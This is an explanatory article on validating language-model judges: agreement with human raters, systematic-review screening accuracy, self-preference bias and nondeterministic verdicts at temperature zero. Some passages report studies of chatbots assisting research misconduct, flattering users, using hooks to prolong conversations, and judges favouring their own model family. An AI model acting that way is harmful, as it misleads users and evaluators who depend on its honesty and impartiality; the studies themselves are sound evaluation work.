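Agreement can be very high when the judge has to apply an explicit definition. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models would help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. The judge labelled a response "compliance" if it assisted with the request, rationalised it or gave useful guidance, and "refusal" if it declined. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 of the 21,600 responses. As judges, GPT-5.5 agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.87. The three people agreed with each other at a Fleiss's kappa of 0.88.

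That comparison slightly favors the judges, because a consensus label removes individual annotators' mistakes, while the human–human figure includes them. Even with individual annotators, the judges' agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, close to the 0.85 to 0.89 between pairs of people.

A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee such results. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested chatbots against nine rules meant to stop them from encouraging emotional dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether each response broke a given rule. In a first check on 90 responses, each with labels from two people, its kappa with the annotators was 0.71, against 0.76 between the annotators. In a second check on 180 new responses, 20 for each rule, the human–human figure was 0.73. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.65, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.59 and GPT-5.4 only 0.44. The pooled values hide large differences between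 rules, as these four show:

| The chatbot should not … | Kappa between people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent personal information | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Express emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Flatter the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Use hooks to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

With only 20 responses per rule, the individual values are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. A chatbot that claims to have a body or a hobby does so explicitly, while detecting flattery requires judging whether praise exceeds what the user's message deserves. People agreed on this 90% of the time, so the rule was clear enough to them, and the judges seem to have used a different threshold for excessive praise.

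The choice of judge also affected the study's main numbers. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79% of the responses checked for them and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49%. Huang and colleagues had revised the rubrics until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, so the wording suited Claude better than the other judges. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed between judges (rank correlations were at least 0.96). The finding that Grok 4.7 broke the rules least often is therefore more reliable than the exact rate at which it broke them, which was 14% with Claude as judge and 19% with GPT-5.4.

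### Screening titles and abstracts

Studies of literature screening usually report sensitivity and specificity. Published judges often find more of the relevant papers than the judge in the running example, but let more irrelevant ones through. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, the account of a two-year research programme, reports sensitivity of 89% to 98% and specificity of 68% to 89% for titles and abstracts. At those rates, a judge screening the 1,000 abstracts would miss 2 to 11 of the 100 relevant papers and send 99 to 288 irrelevant ones to a full reading. The example's judge misses 30 relevant papers and sends 50 irrelevant ones, and most review teams would rather do the extra reading than miss that many relevant papers.

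*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. The reviews had only 20 to 70 eligible studies each, so these percentages are imprecise. For example, a model that finds 18 of 20 eligible studies has a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 97%.

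Agreement also depends on the prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, using four reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the published results. Average sensitivity was 84% and average specificity 37%. With that specificity, a judge would wrongly include about 570 of the 900 irrelevant abstracts in the running example. Adding the review's selection criteria to the prompt raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by 8 points. However, the prompts with the best F1 had a sensitivity of only 72%, which would miss 28 relevant papers in the example. Like balanced accuracy, F1 doesn't reflect how much worse it is to miss a relevant paper than to read an irrelevant one.

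Results also depend on which papers a study counts as relevant. The small models in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* could reach perfect sensitivity for papers that passed full-text screening, though they also let through many irrelevant ones. This test is easier than finding every paper that people passed on the abstract alone, because full-text screening has already removed the doubtful cases. It is arguably also more useful, because only papers that pass full-text screening end up in the review.

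Some teams already use a judge to decide how closely people check each paper. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, a scoping review, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove papers with clearly unrelated titles, then to sort the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. A reviewer checked the titles at levels 2 and 3 and read the full abstracts at levels 4 and 5. The team reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 84% for each step.

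### Full texts, data extraction and risk of bias

At the full-text stage, the two-year programme achieved a sensitivity of at least 99% but a specificity of only 6% to 22%. The researchers had tuned the system to miss no eligible papers, so it passed at least 78% of the papers it should have rejected and saved little work. Its accuracy was still 75% to 93%, but only because most papers at that stage were eligible.

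When the programme's system extracted data such as sample sizes and effects from each paper, the values it extracted were 98% to 100% accurate, but it found only 85% to 98% of the values it should have. It missed more when papers had several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. Missing non-significant findings is a concern for any review that pools results, because it makes a treatment look more effective. A person who checks only the extracted values would not notice the missing ones.

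Review teams also rate each study's risk of bias, which is how likely it is that flaws in its design distorted its results. Good results on screening or data extraction are weak evidence that a model can do this well, because a model that can copy the number of dropouts from a paper still has to judge whether they matter. Cochrane, a major publisher of systematic reviews in health care, chose only screening and data extraction tools for its current trial of AI, so the trial will not test how well AI rates risk of bias.

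### What Cochrane and its partners require

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence allow authors to use AI in the evidence reviews they publish. Authors must show that the tool does not compromise the rigour of their review, keep it under human oversight and report any use that makes or suggests a judgement. They remain responsible for the result. The statement also gives a human baseline, an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study when one person screens abstracts alone, as often happens in rapid reviews. The better judges described above are in that range, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could serve as a second reviewer in such cases.

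Cochrane's advice has since become more specific. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) recommends "proceed with mitigations" for every tool based on a large language model. Review authors must either have people verify the output or validate the tool within their own review, even if the tool has good published results.

Flemyng acknowledges that reviewers have not agreed on what counts as good enough. Cochrane's CESAR trial, which will cover roughly 15 review updates, drops a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For full-text screening, specificity must also be at least 50%, which the two-year programme's system would not meet. For extraction, the trial drops tools that make major errors in more than 3% of cases. Cochrane expected results in the latter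 part of 2026.

The judge in the running example, with a sensitivity of 70%, would fail. A judge that found 90 of the 100 relevant papers would also fail, narrowly, because the upper end of its interval is 94.5%. But one that found 18 of 20 would stay in the trial, because its upper end is 97%. The rule drops a tool only when the evidence against it is strong, so passing a small test does not show that a tool is good.

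### Why some tasks are easier

Judges do better when they have a reference answer to check against. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could often solve such problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each question first and put its solution in the grading prompt, it failed in only 3 of 20 trials. GPT-4 is an old model, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 96% of the labels on JudgeBench without a reference answer, but the method still makes sense for any question that is hard for the judge.

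Judges also agree with people more often when the answers differ widely in quality. In the same study, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A validation study that pairs strong chatbots with weak ones will therefore overstate how well the judge can compare two versions of the same chatbot. Intermediate grades are similarly hard to agree on. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six judges graded how models used software tools, and their disagreements with each other were concentrated on the half-mark for partial credit.

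Rare labels also lower kappa, as the running example showed. One of the five reviews in the screening comparison had 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records. A judge that kept all 20 and rejected 97% of the records would save people most of the reading, but its kappa would be only 0.28. Refusals were common in SciIntBench, which helps explain why its kappas are so much higher.

### Favouring a model's own answers

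Random errors partly cancel out over many items, but a judge that favours answers from its own model family gives that family an advantage in every comparison. High scores for the judge's own answers don't prove this bias, since those answers may be better. To check for it, researchers have to compare the judge's scores with those given by people or by judges from other companies.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so the team could not tell whether self-preference was the cause. Newer studies with explicit rubrics have found smaller effects. In SciIntBench, where refusing is the desired behaviour, GPT-5.5 counted 0.98 percentage points more refusals than Claude Opus 4.7 did in responses from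 OpenAI models. The difference was 0.10 points in responses from Anthropic models.

The evidence of self-preference in EUDAIMONIA is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 found violations in 31% of the checks on its own responses, while GPT-5.4 found them in 43% of the same checks. This gap may not reflect self-preference, because Claude was almost equally lenient towards Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, finding violations in 33% of checks against GPT-5.4's 45%. GPT-5.4 was also stricter than Claude on GPT-5.4's own responses. After adjusting for the judges differing most on certain kinds of model, Huang and colleagues found an advantage of about four points for the Claude Opus models when GPT-5.4 was the comparison, but little sign of one against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

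Four points can matter when models' scores are close. Claude's verdicts put GPT-5.5 at 27.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 28.5%, while GPT-5.4's verdicts put them 6.5 points apart. A laboratory that tests its own model should use at least one judge from another company, and should be especially careful with open-ended preferences, where no rubric constrains how the judge chooses.

Language model judges seem to favour long answers less than they used to. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists those answers contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, although some still favoured an answer because of its position. They warn that they used only one prompt. A low correlation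 on ordinary answers also doesn't show how a judge would treat deliberately padded ones.

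## What can be concluded when human agreement was never measured?

Some studies publish a judge's labels without comparing any of them with human labels. Others compare the judge with one person, so readers learn how often the judge matched that person but not how often a second person would have matched the first.

### No human labels

If the team in the running example had no human labels, it would know only that the judge included 120 abstracts and excluded 880. Those totals fit a judge that found 70 of the 100 relevant papers, one that found all 100 and added 20 irrelevant ones, or one that picked 120 abstracts at random and found about 12. The totals don't show that the collection contains any relevant papers. The two-year research programme on literature reviews reported specificity of up to 89% for titles and abstracts, and a judge with that specificity would include 110 of 1,000 abstracts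 if none of them were relevant.

The team could still truthfully report that a particular model, with a particular prompt, included 12% of the abstracts, but not that about 12% of the abstracts were relevant.

### Labels from one person

Suppose instead that a single reviewer had produced the 100 inclusions in the example. Cochrane and its partners estimate a 13% risk that a lone screener wrongly excludes a relevant study. At that rate, if all 100 inclusions were correct, about 115 papers would be relevant and the reviewer would have missed 15. The judge's 50 apparent false alarms might include all 15 or none. The judge's true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 61% to 74%, although the comparison with the reviewer gives 70%.

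The same uncertainty affects kappa. Suppose that the judge and two equally good reviewers make unrelated errors, and that all three include about as many abstracts as they should. The kappa between the judge and one reviewer is then the product of each one's kappa with the correct labels:

$$\kappa_{\text{judge, reviewer}} = \kappa_{\text{judge, truth}} \times \kappa_{\text{reviewer, truth}}$$

By the same rule, the kappa between the two reviewers is the square of each reviewer's kappa with the correct labels. So even a judge that always gave the correct label could reach only the square root of the human–human kappa when compared with one reviewer. The table shows what a judge–human kappa of 0.6 would mean at different levels of human–human agreement.

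| Kappa between reviewers | Highest kappa a judge could reach with one reviewer | Each reviewer's kappa with the truth | The judge's kappa with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the judge is much worse than a reviewer. In the third it is as good as one, and in the last it is better than both reviewers. A reader who knows only the 0.6 cannot tell which row applies. In practice, errors are rarely unrelated, because people and models tend to misjudge the same difficult abstracts. Shared errors raise agreement, so the last column can make a judge look better than it is.

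### How often researchers skip the comparison

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for papers on labelling data with language models in computational social science, and kept 93 of the 1,592 they found. Of the 93 papers, 85 recommended using the models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 (56%) disregarded validation. Papers that did cover validation mostly relied on simple performance measures.

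This doesn't mean that 48 studies had no human labels. Of the 93 papers in the review, 77 tested models on existing datasets, so at least 32 of the 48 must have done so. The 48 seem to have fallen short by recommending models for other people's data without addressing how to check them there. The review covered papers that test models on labelling tasks or advise researchers on using them, so it gives no rate for ordinary studies that simply apply a judge. That rate could be higher, since researchers who only apply a judge have less reason to collect human labels than people who write about methods.

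Other researchers describe the problem without counting how often it occurs. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) write in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that many studies never explicitly measure how well the model matches people. In software engineering, Imran and Zaman (2026) use earlier evaluations in *OLAF* to report that some studies give only raw accuracy, and that authors often leave out prompts, model versions and settings.

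### Why a second model is no substitute

A team without human labels can easily get labels from another model, but two models may agree because they make the same mistakes. If two judges excluded the same 30 of 100 relevant papers and included the same 50 irrelevant ones, their kappa with each other would be 1, but each would have a sensitivity of 0.70.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) graded GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared each analysis with the Court's own reasoning and scored how comprehensively it handled each of four legal steps, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step.

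On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for the students. But the judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Without the students' scores, a reader would have seen moderate agreement between three models from different companies and no sign of a problem.

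Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. Their figures support the claim of reliability only for comprehensiveness, because on conciseness the judges' alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11. The claim that the judges are not a valid substitute is hard to establish with such noisy human scores. The students' scores clustered at 4 and 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low alpha to this narrow range, which leaves few real differences to agree on. The judges spread their scores more widely, at least for the analyses that GPT-5.4 wrote without legal guidance, which may explain part of their higher alpha.

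Low agreement between the students also limits how well any judge could have done. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of single raters. For three raters at 0.09, it gives

$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} = 0.23$$

The square root of this, 0.48, is roughly the highest correlation a judge could have with the students' average, even if it captured everything their scores had in common. By that standard, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable, while Claude's 0.16 is still poor. The true limit may be higher, because alpha also counts one student's consistently stricter scoring as disagreement. The ranking of GPT-5.4's three prompts is better supported, since all the students and all the judges put them in the same order.

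### The alternative annotator test

To decide whether a judge can replace people, Calderon and colleagues compare it with individual human annotators. At least three people label the same random sample of items, and the test then goes as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who chose the judge's label, and the share who chose the left-out person's label.
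2. Calculate how often the judge matched the others at least as well as the left-out person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance for cost from the person's figure, because human labels are more expensive. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
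4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's reduced figure. If it is, the judge wins against that person.
5. Repeat this for each person, correct for the number of tests and count the wins. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three expert reviewers label 100 abstracts, and the judge is compared with the first reviewer on how well each matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 8 abstracts, the first reviewer does on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 88% and the reviewer 92%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to score significantly above 72%, which it does (*t* = 3.6). With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold is 82%, and the judge's score is not significantly higher (*t* = 1.3).

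The allowance can therefore determine the result. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should justify their choice of allowance and make it before they see the results.

The t-test needs at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. With an allowance of 0.1, a good judge typically needed 100 to 150 items to pass.

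A suggested variant for a team with only one expert is to recruit less qualified people to label the same items, then test whether the judge or the recruits match the expert more closely. This helps the team choose between a judge and the recruits it could afford, but it doesn't show whether a second expert would agree with the first. The comparison also favors the judge if the recruits label poorly.

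### What a pass leaves open

A useless judge can pass the test when one label is rare. For example, three expert reviewers might agree on all 100 abstracts in a set, 10 of which are relevant. A judge that excludes every abstract ties with each reviewer on 90 and loses on 10, so it scores 90% and the reviewer scores 100%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge only needs to score above 80%, so it wins against all three reviewers despite finding none of the relevant papers.

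Calderon and colleagues describe the same weakness in a summary-rating task where 89% of the majority scores were 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. If the relevant and irrelevant abstracts have equal total weight, the judge that excludes everything drops to 50% and fails, so a screening team should use this weighting.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to datasets in which different people labelled different items. They repeatedly resample the items, draw three human labels for each, replace one with the judge's label and recalculate alpha. By default, a judge passes if they can be statistically confident that the swap increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. They checked the method on a set of images with known correct labels. Eight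 of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset with a standard prompt and in 95 with each judge's best prompt, although trying several prompts gives more chances to pass by luck. Results depended mainly on the task. On the Loneliness dataset, people agreed at an alpha of 0.90, but no judge passed with the standard prompt, and even the best one lowered alpha to 0.61. High human agreement on a task therefore does not guarantee that a judge will do well. Baumann and colleagues likewise found no correlation between human agreement and the risk that a model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion.

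When human agreement is very low, passing the test means almost nothing, because replacing one noisy label with another changes little. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which would exclude the law students' comprehensiveness scores.

A judge can also pass the test while disagreeing with a particular group of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one judge passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. The test also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators, because human labels are its only reference.

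### Comparing with a second human coding

Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, propose a two-part standard. The models' labels must differ from a human coding no more than two independent human codings differ from each other, and the study must reach the same conclusions with the models' labels as with the human ones. They had three new research assistants recode participants' messages from three published experiments, and had three language models code the same messages from the same materials.

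The models agreed with the new human coding at an average kappa of 0.750, while the new and original human codings agreed at 0.682. The second figure may be a lenient benchmark because the original teams used varying methods and numbers of coders, so some of the disagreement between the human codings may come from differences in procedure rather than ambiguous messages. The models did slightly worse by another measure, as their labels differed from the new human coding by 4.2% on average, compared with 2.8% between the two human codings. Baranski and colleagues report that this gap is not statistically significant, but a small study could miss a real difference. Omar and colleagues' test is stricter on this point, because a judge fails when the evidence is too uncertain.

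The second part of the standard exists because human coders also make mistakes. Baranski and colleagues treat human labels as a noisy signal of the truth, and the models' labels as a noisy signal of the human labels. Under this assumption, the models can agree well with people and still be further from the truth than people are, perhaps far enough to hide a real relationship in the data. One of the three experiments had found that an efficient outcome was more likely when a participant's message contained a promise. The result held with both the new human labels (*z* = 3.61) and the models' labels (*z* = 4.68).

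Few new studies could apply the second part in full, because it requires human labels for all the data, and a team that has those doesn't need a judge. It is easier to follow Baranski and colleagues' advice to have assistants code part of the data and look at where the models differ. In their data, groups of participants had developed shorthand that the assistants understood but the models misread. After the researchers explained this shorthand in the prompt, agreement on the worst category became substantial and the models' labels reproduced all the original results.

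### Items with more than one defensible label

Raters can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater could reasonably defend several labels, a condition it calls rating indeterminacy. Most studies still make each rater pick one label, so people and models may choose different labels even when they see the item in the same way.

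Suppose that people and two judge models label 100 chatbot replies as toxic or not toxic. Thirty replies are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly not, and either label is defensible for the other 40. When people have to choose one label, they call all 40 ambiguous replies toxic. Judge A labels every clear reply correctly but calls the ambiguous ones not toxic, so it agrees with people on 60% of the replies. Judge B calls the ambiguous replies toxic but mislabels 15 clear ones, so it agrees with people on 85%. A team that picked the judge with the higher agreement would choose B, even though only B mislabeled any clear replies.

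Guerdan and colleagues avoid this by asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected by theirs. The difference should be small when most items have one clear answer.

In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in human labels. People may interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, or find several labels reasonable and have to choose one. Kappa does not distinguish these sources, so the cause of a low value may be unclear even when a study reports human–human agreement. A simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A review team could then read the full papers for those abstracts.

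Researchers who mark several labels still have to decide how to report the results. In the toxicity example, the share of toxic replies is 70% by the people's labels and 30% by judge A's. Both figures are defensible, but publishing only one would hide how much the share depends on the 40 ambiguous replies.

### What a reader can still check

If a team has archived the items and the judge's labels, other researchers can measure agreement after publication. They can have two people who haven't seen the judge's labels independently code a random sample, then compare those people's labels with each other and with the judge's. This works even if the provider has withdrawn the original model.

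In the running example, two readers might code all 120 inclusions and a random 200 of the 880 exclusions. At two abstracts a minute, this would take each of them less than three hours. After resolving their disagreements, they would expect to find about seven relevant papers among the 200 exclusions. Finding seven would give a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 62 missed papers in the whole collection, which puts the judge's sensitivity between 53% and 82%. Even if they found none, the judge could still have missed about 17.

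Sometimes a team has already done part of this work. Imran and Zaman recommend keeping 50 to 100 items labelled by at least two experts, and a reader could use such a set to calculate both kinds of agreement. The set would overstate agreement, however, if the team had kept only items on which the experts agreed.

Without the items, a reader can only try plausible error rates. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would include 12% of the abstracts if 2.5% were relevant, but a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98% would also include 12% if about 15% were relevant. If the study's conclusion holds at both 2.5% and 15%, the missing comparison with human labels matters less, but otherwise the published labels aren't enough to tell whether the conclusion is correct.

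Some information cannot be recovered later. If a team deleted its interview transcripts to protect participants and published only totals, nobody can measure agreement on the transcripts. New coders may also misread shorthand or slang that the original researchers could have asked about. Nor can they see how many prompts the team tried before choosing one. Baumann and colleagues warn that deliberate manipulation of this kind is almost impossible to detect afterwards.

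## Why do verdicts change at temperature zero?

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can differ slightly from run to run. If "include" and "exclude" have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change the verdict. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. At a rate of 95%, 50 out of 1,000 abstracts would get a different verdict on a second run.

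### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers do most of a language model's arithmetic in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company's researcher Horace He, gives an example with three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format only has room for 1,250. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Ordinary Python code gives these results for the same three numbers:

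$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 disappears when it is added to a much larger number. The article also reports adding eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders. This produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Language models normally use number formats with fewer digits than Python's, which makes these errors larger. The most common format, bfloat16, keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. The table shows the gap between neighbouring numbers near 20, a plausible score for a likely token.

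| Format | Bits per number | Binary digits after the leading one | Distance between neighbours near 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | 7 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.016 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.000002 |

### How other people's requests change the order

Rounding alone would not make the verdicts vary if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. A common explanation is that the order changes because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work at once and finish in an unpredictable sequence. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, arguing that although kernels, the programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, can add numbers in the order in which cores finish, the ones that language models use to generate text normally don't. When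 the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

By this account, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return the same answers, but the set of requests changes. To save time, the server processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a row among several cores and then adds their partial sums. This changes the order in which the numbers are added.

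An abstract sent during a busy afternoon may get slightly different scores from the same abstract sent at night, even with the same model, prompt and settings. The researcher can't see how many other people are using the service at either time. Thinking Machines Lab calls a kernel batch-invariant if the batch size doesn't affect the result for each request. Most kernels are not batch-invariant, and the problem also affects models run on CPUs or Google's TPUs.

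Caching can also cause variation in judge pipelines. Judge prompts usually begin with the same instructions, and servers often store and reuse the computation for this shared opening. Depending on the kernel, a request that reuses the stored part can add numbers in a different order from one that starts from scratch. The server may therefore process the first abstract in a run differently from the five-hundredth, or from the same abstract in a second run.

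### From a rounding error to a different verdict

Suppose that the judge's exact scores are 20.05 for "include" and 20.00 for "exclude". In bfloat16, both round to 20.000, so they tie. SGLang, a widely used program for running open-weight models, breaks ties by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues describe in *LLM-42* (2026). If a different order of addition had raised the score for "exclude" to 20.07, it would have rounded to 20.125, and "exclude" would have won.

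A lead of one rounding step, 0.125, gives two candidates probabilities of 53% and 47%. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of a model diverging where the candidates were about this close. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A difference of 0.125 would produce the ratio in the first run, so a single rounding step is enough to explain the change.

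In most verdicts, the two scores are further apart. They differ by about three steps when the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and by 37 steps when they are 99% and 1%. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities changed when they ran the same questions alongside different sets of other prompts. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was similar for all four models, which had 8 to 12 billion parameters, and on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

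Fu and colleagues suggest that researchers could use token probabilities from a single run to estimate how much their results might change between runs. This is easy for a judge that answers in one word, if the provider returns the probabilities. The review team could list the abstracts for which "include" had a probability between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, and have a person decide those.

The changed verdicts would not show in the totals. If 20 of the 1,000 abstracts were so borderline that each verdict was effectively a coin toss, two runs would differ on about 10 of them, but both could easily include 120 abstracts.

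*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of judges that compare the safety of two answers, also found votes that changed at temperature zero. It argues that a changed vote may not be a fault, because the two answers may be about equally safe. This is reasonable for preferences, where a tie is acceptable. But a screening judge has to include or exclude each paper, so it can wrongly exclude a borderline one.

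### Why reasoning before the verdict makes it worse

Once two runs differ by a single token, the model calculates the next token from different text in each run, so their differences are no longer limited to rounding errors.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the 103rd, 992 answers said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

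Gond and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They processed 350 requests one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server would batch them. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed. After that, most answers shared almost no further stretch of text with the original.

The risk grows with the length of the reasoning. If each token had a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, a one-word verdict would change in 0.1% of runs, but 200 tokens of reasoning would diverge in 18% of runs. Many of those differences would be harmless, such as a synonym, but others could lead the judge to discuss a study's sample size before its design and perhaps reach a different conclusion.

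When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probability of the final word is a poor guide to how stable the verdict is. After writing two paragraphs on why a paper fails the criteria, the model will give "exclude" a probability near 100%, even if at the start it was almost as likely to argue for including the paper.

### How much precision and hardware matter

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on overall test scores. They ran four open-weight models with greedy decoding under 12 conditions, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models reason at length before answering. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 conditions, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests.

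| Model | AIME 2024, bfloat16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to less than three problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point.

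The wording of the answers varied far more than the scores. In bfloat16, over 90% of that model's MATH500 answers differed at some point in the text between conditions, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Differently worded answers often reached the same result, and where they didn't, gains on some problems could offset losses on others. This variation is less of a problem for a study that reports only an average than for one that uses each label separately, such as a literature review that discards papers based on their labels.

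These models were all small, and none was acting as a judge. The reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 tokens, much more than most judges need for an abstract. The figures therefore can't tell us how often verdicts would change in a screening pipeline, but they show that another team using the same open-weight model and settings may fail to reproduce individual outputs just because its GPUs are different.

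### When nobody sets the temperature

Some judges vary much more than rounding would explain because they never ran at temperature zero. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source tool for safety evaluations from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code calls a language model as the grader but does not set a temperature or a seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The provider therefore applies its default temperature of 1.0 without warning.

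Tamba ran the same items 20 times. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, runs disagreed up to about 50% of the time, as often as coin tosses would. A developer who ran the tool once would have seen only a pass or fail, with no sign of this disagreement. Developers may use such verdicts to help decide whether to release a model.

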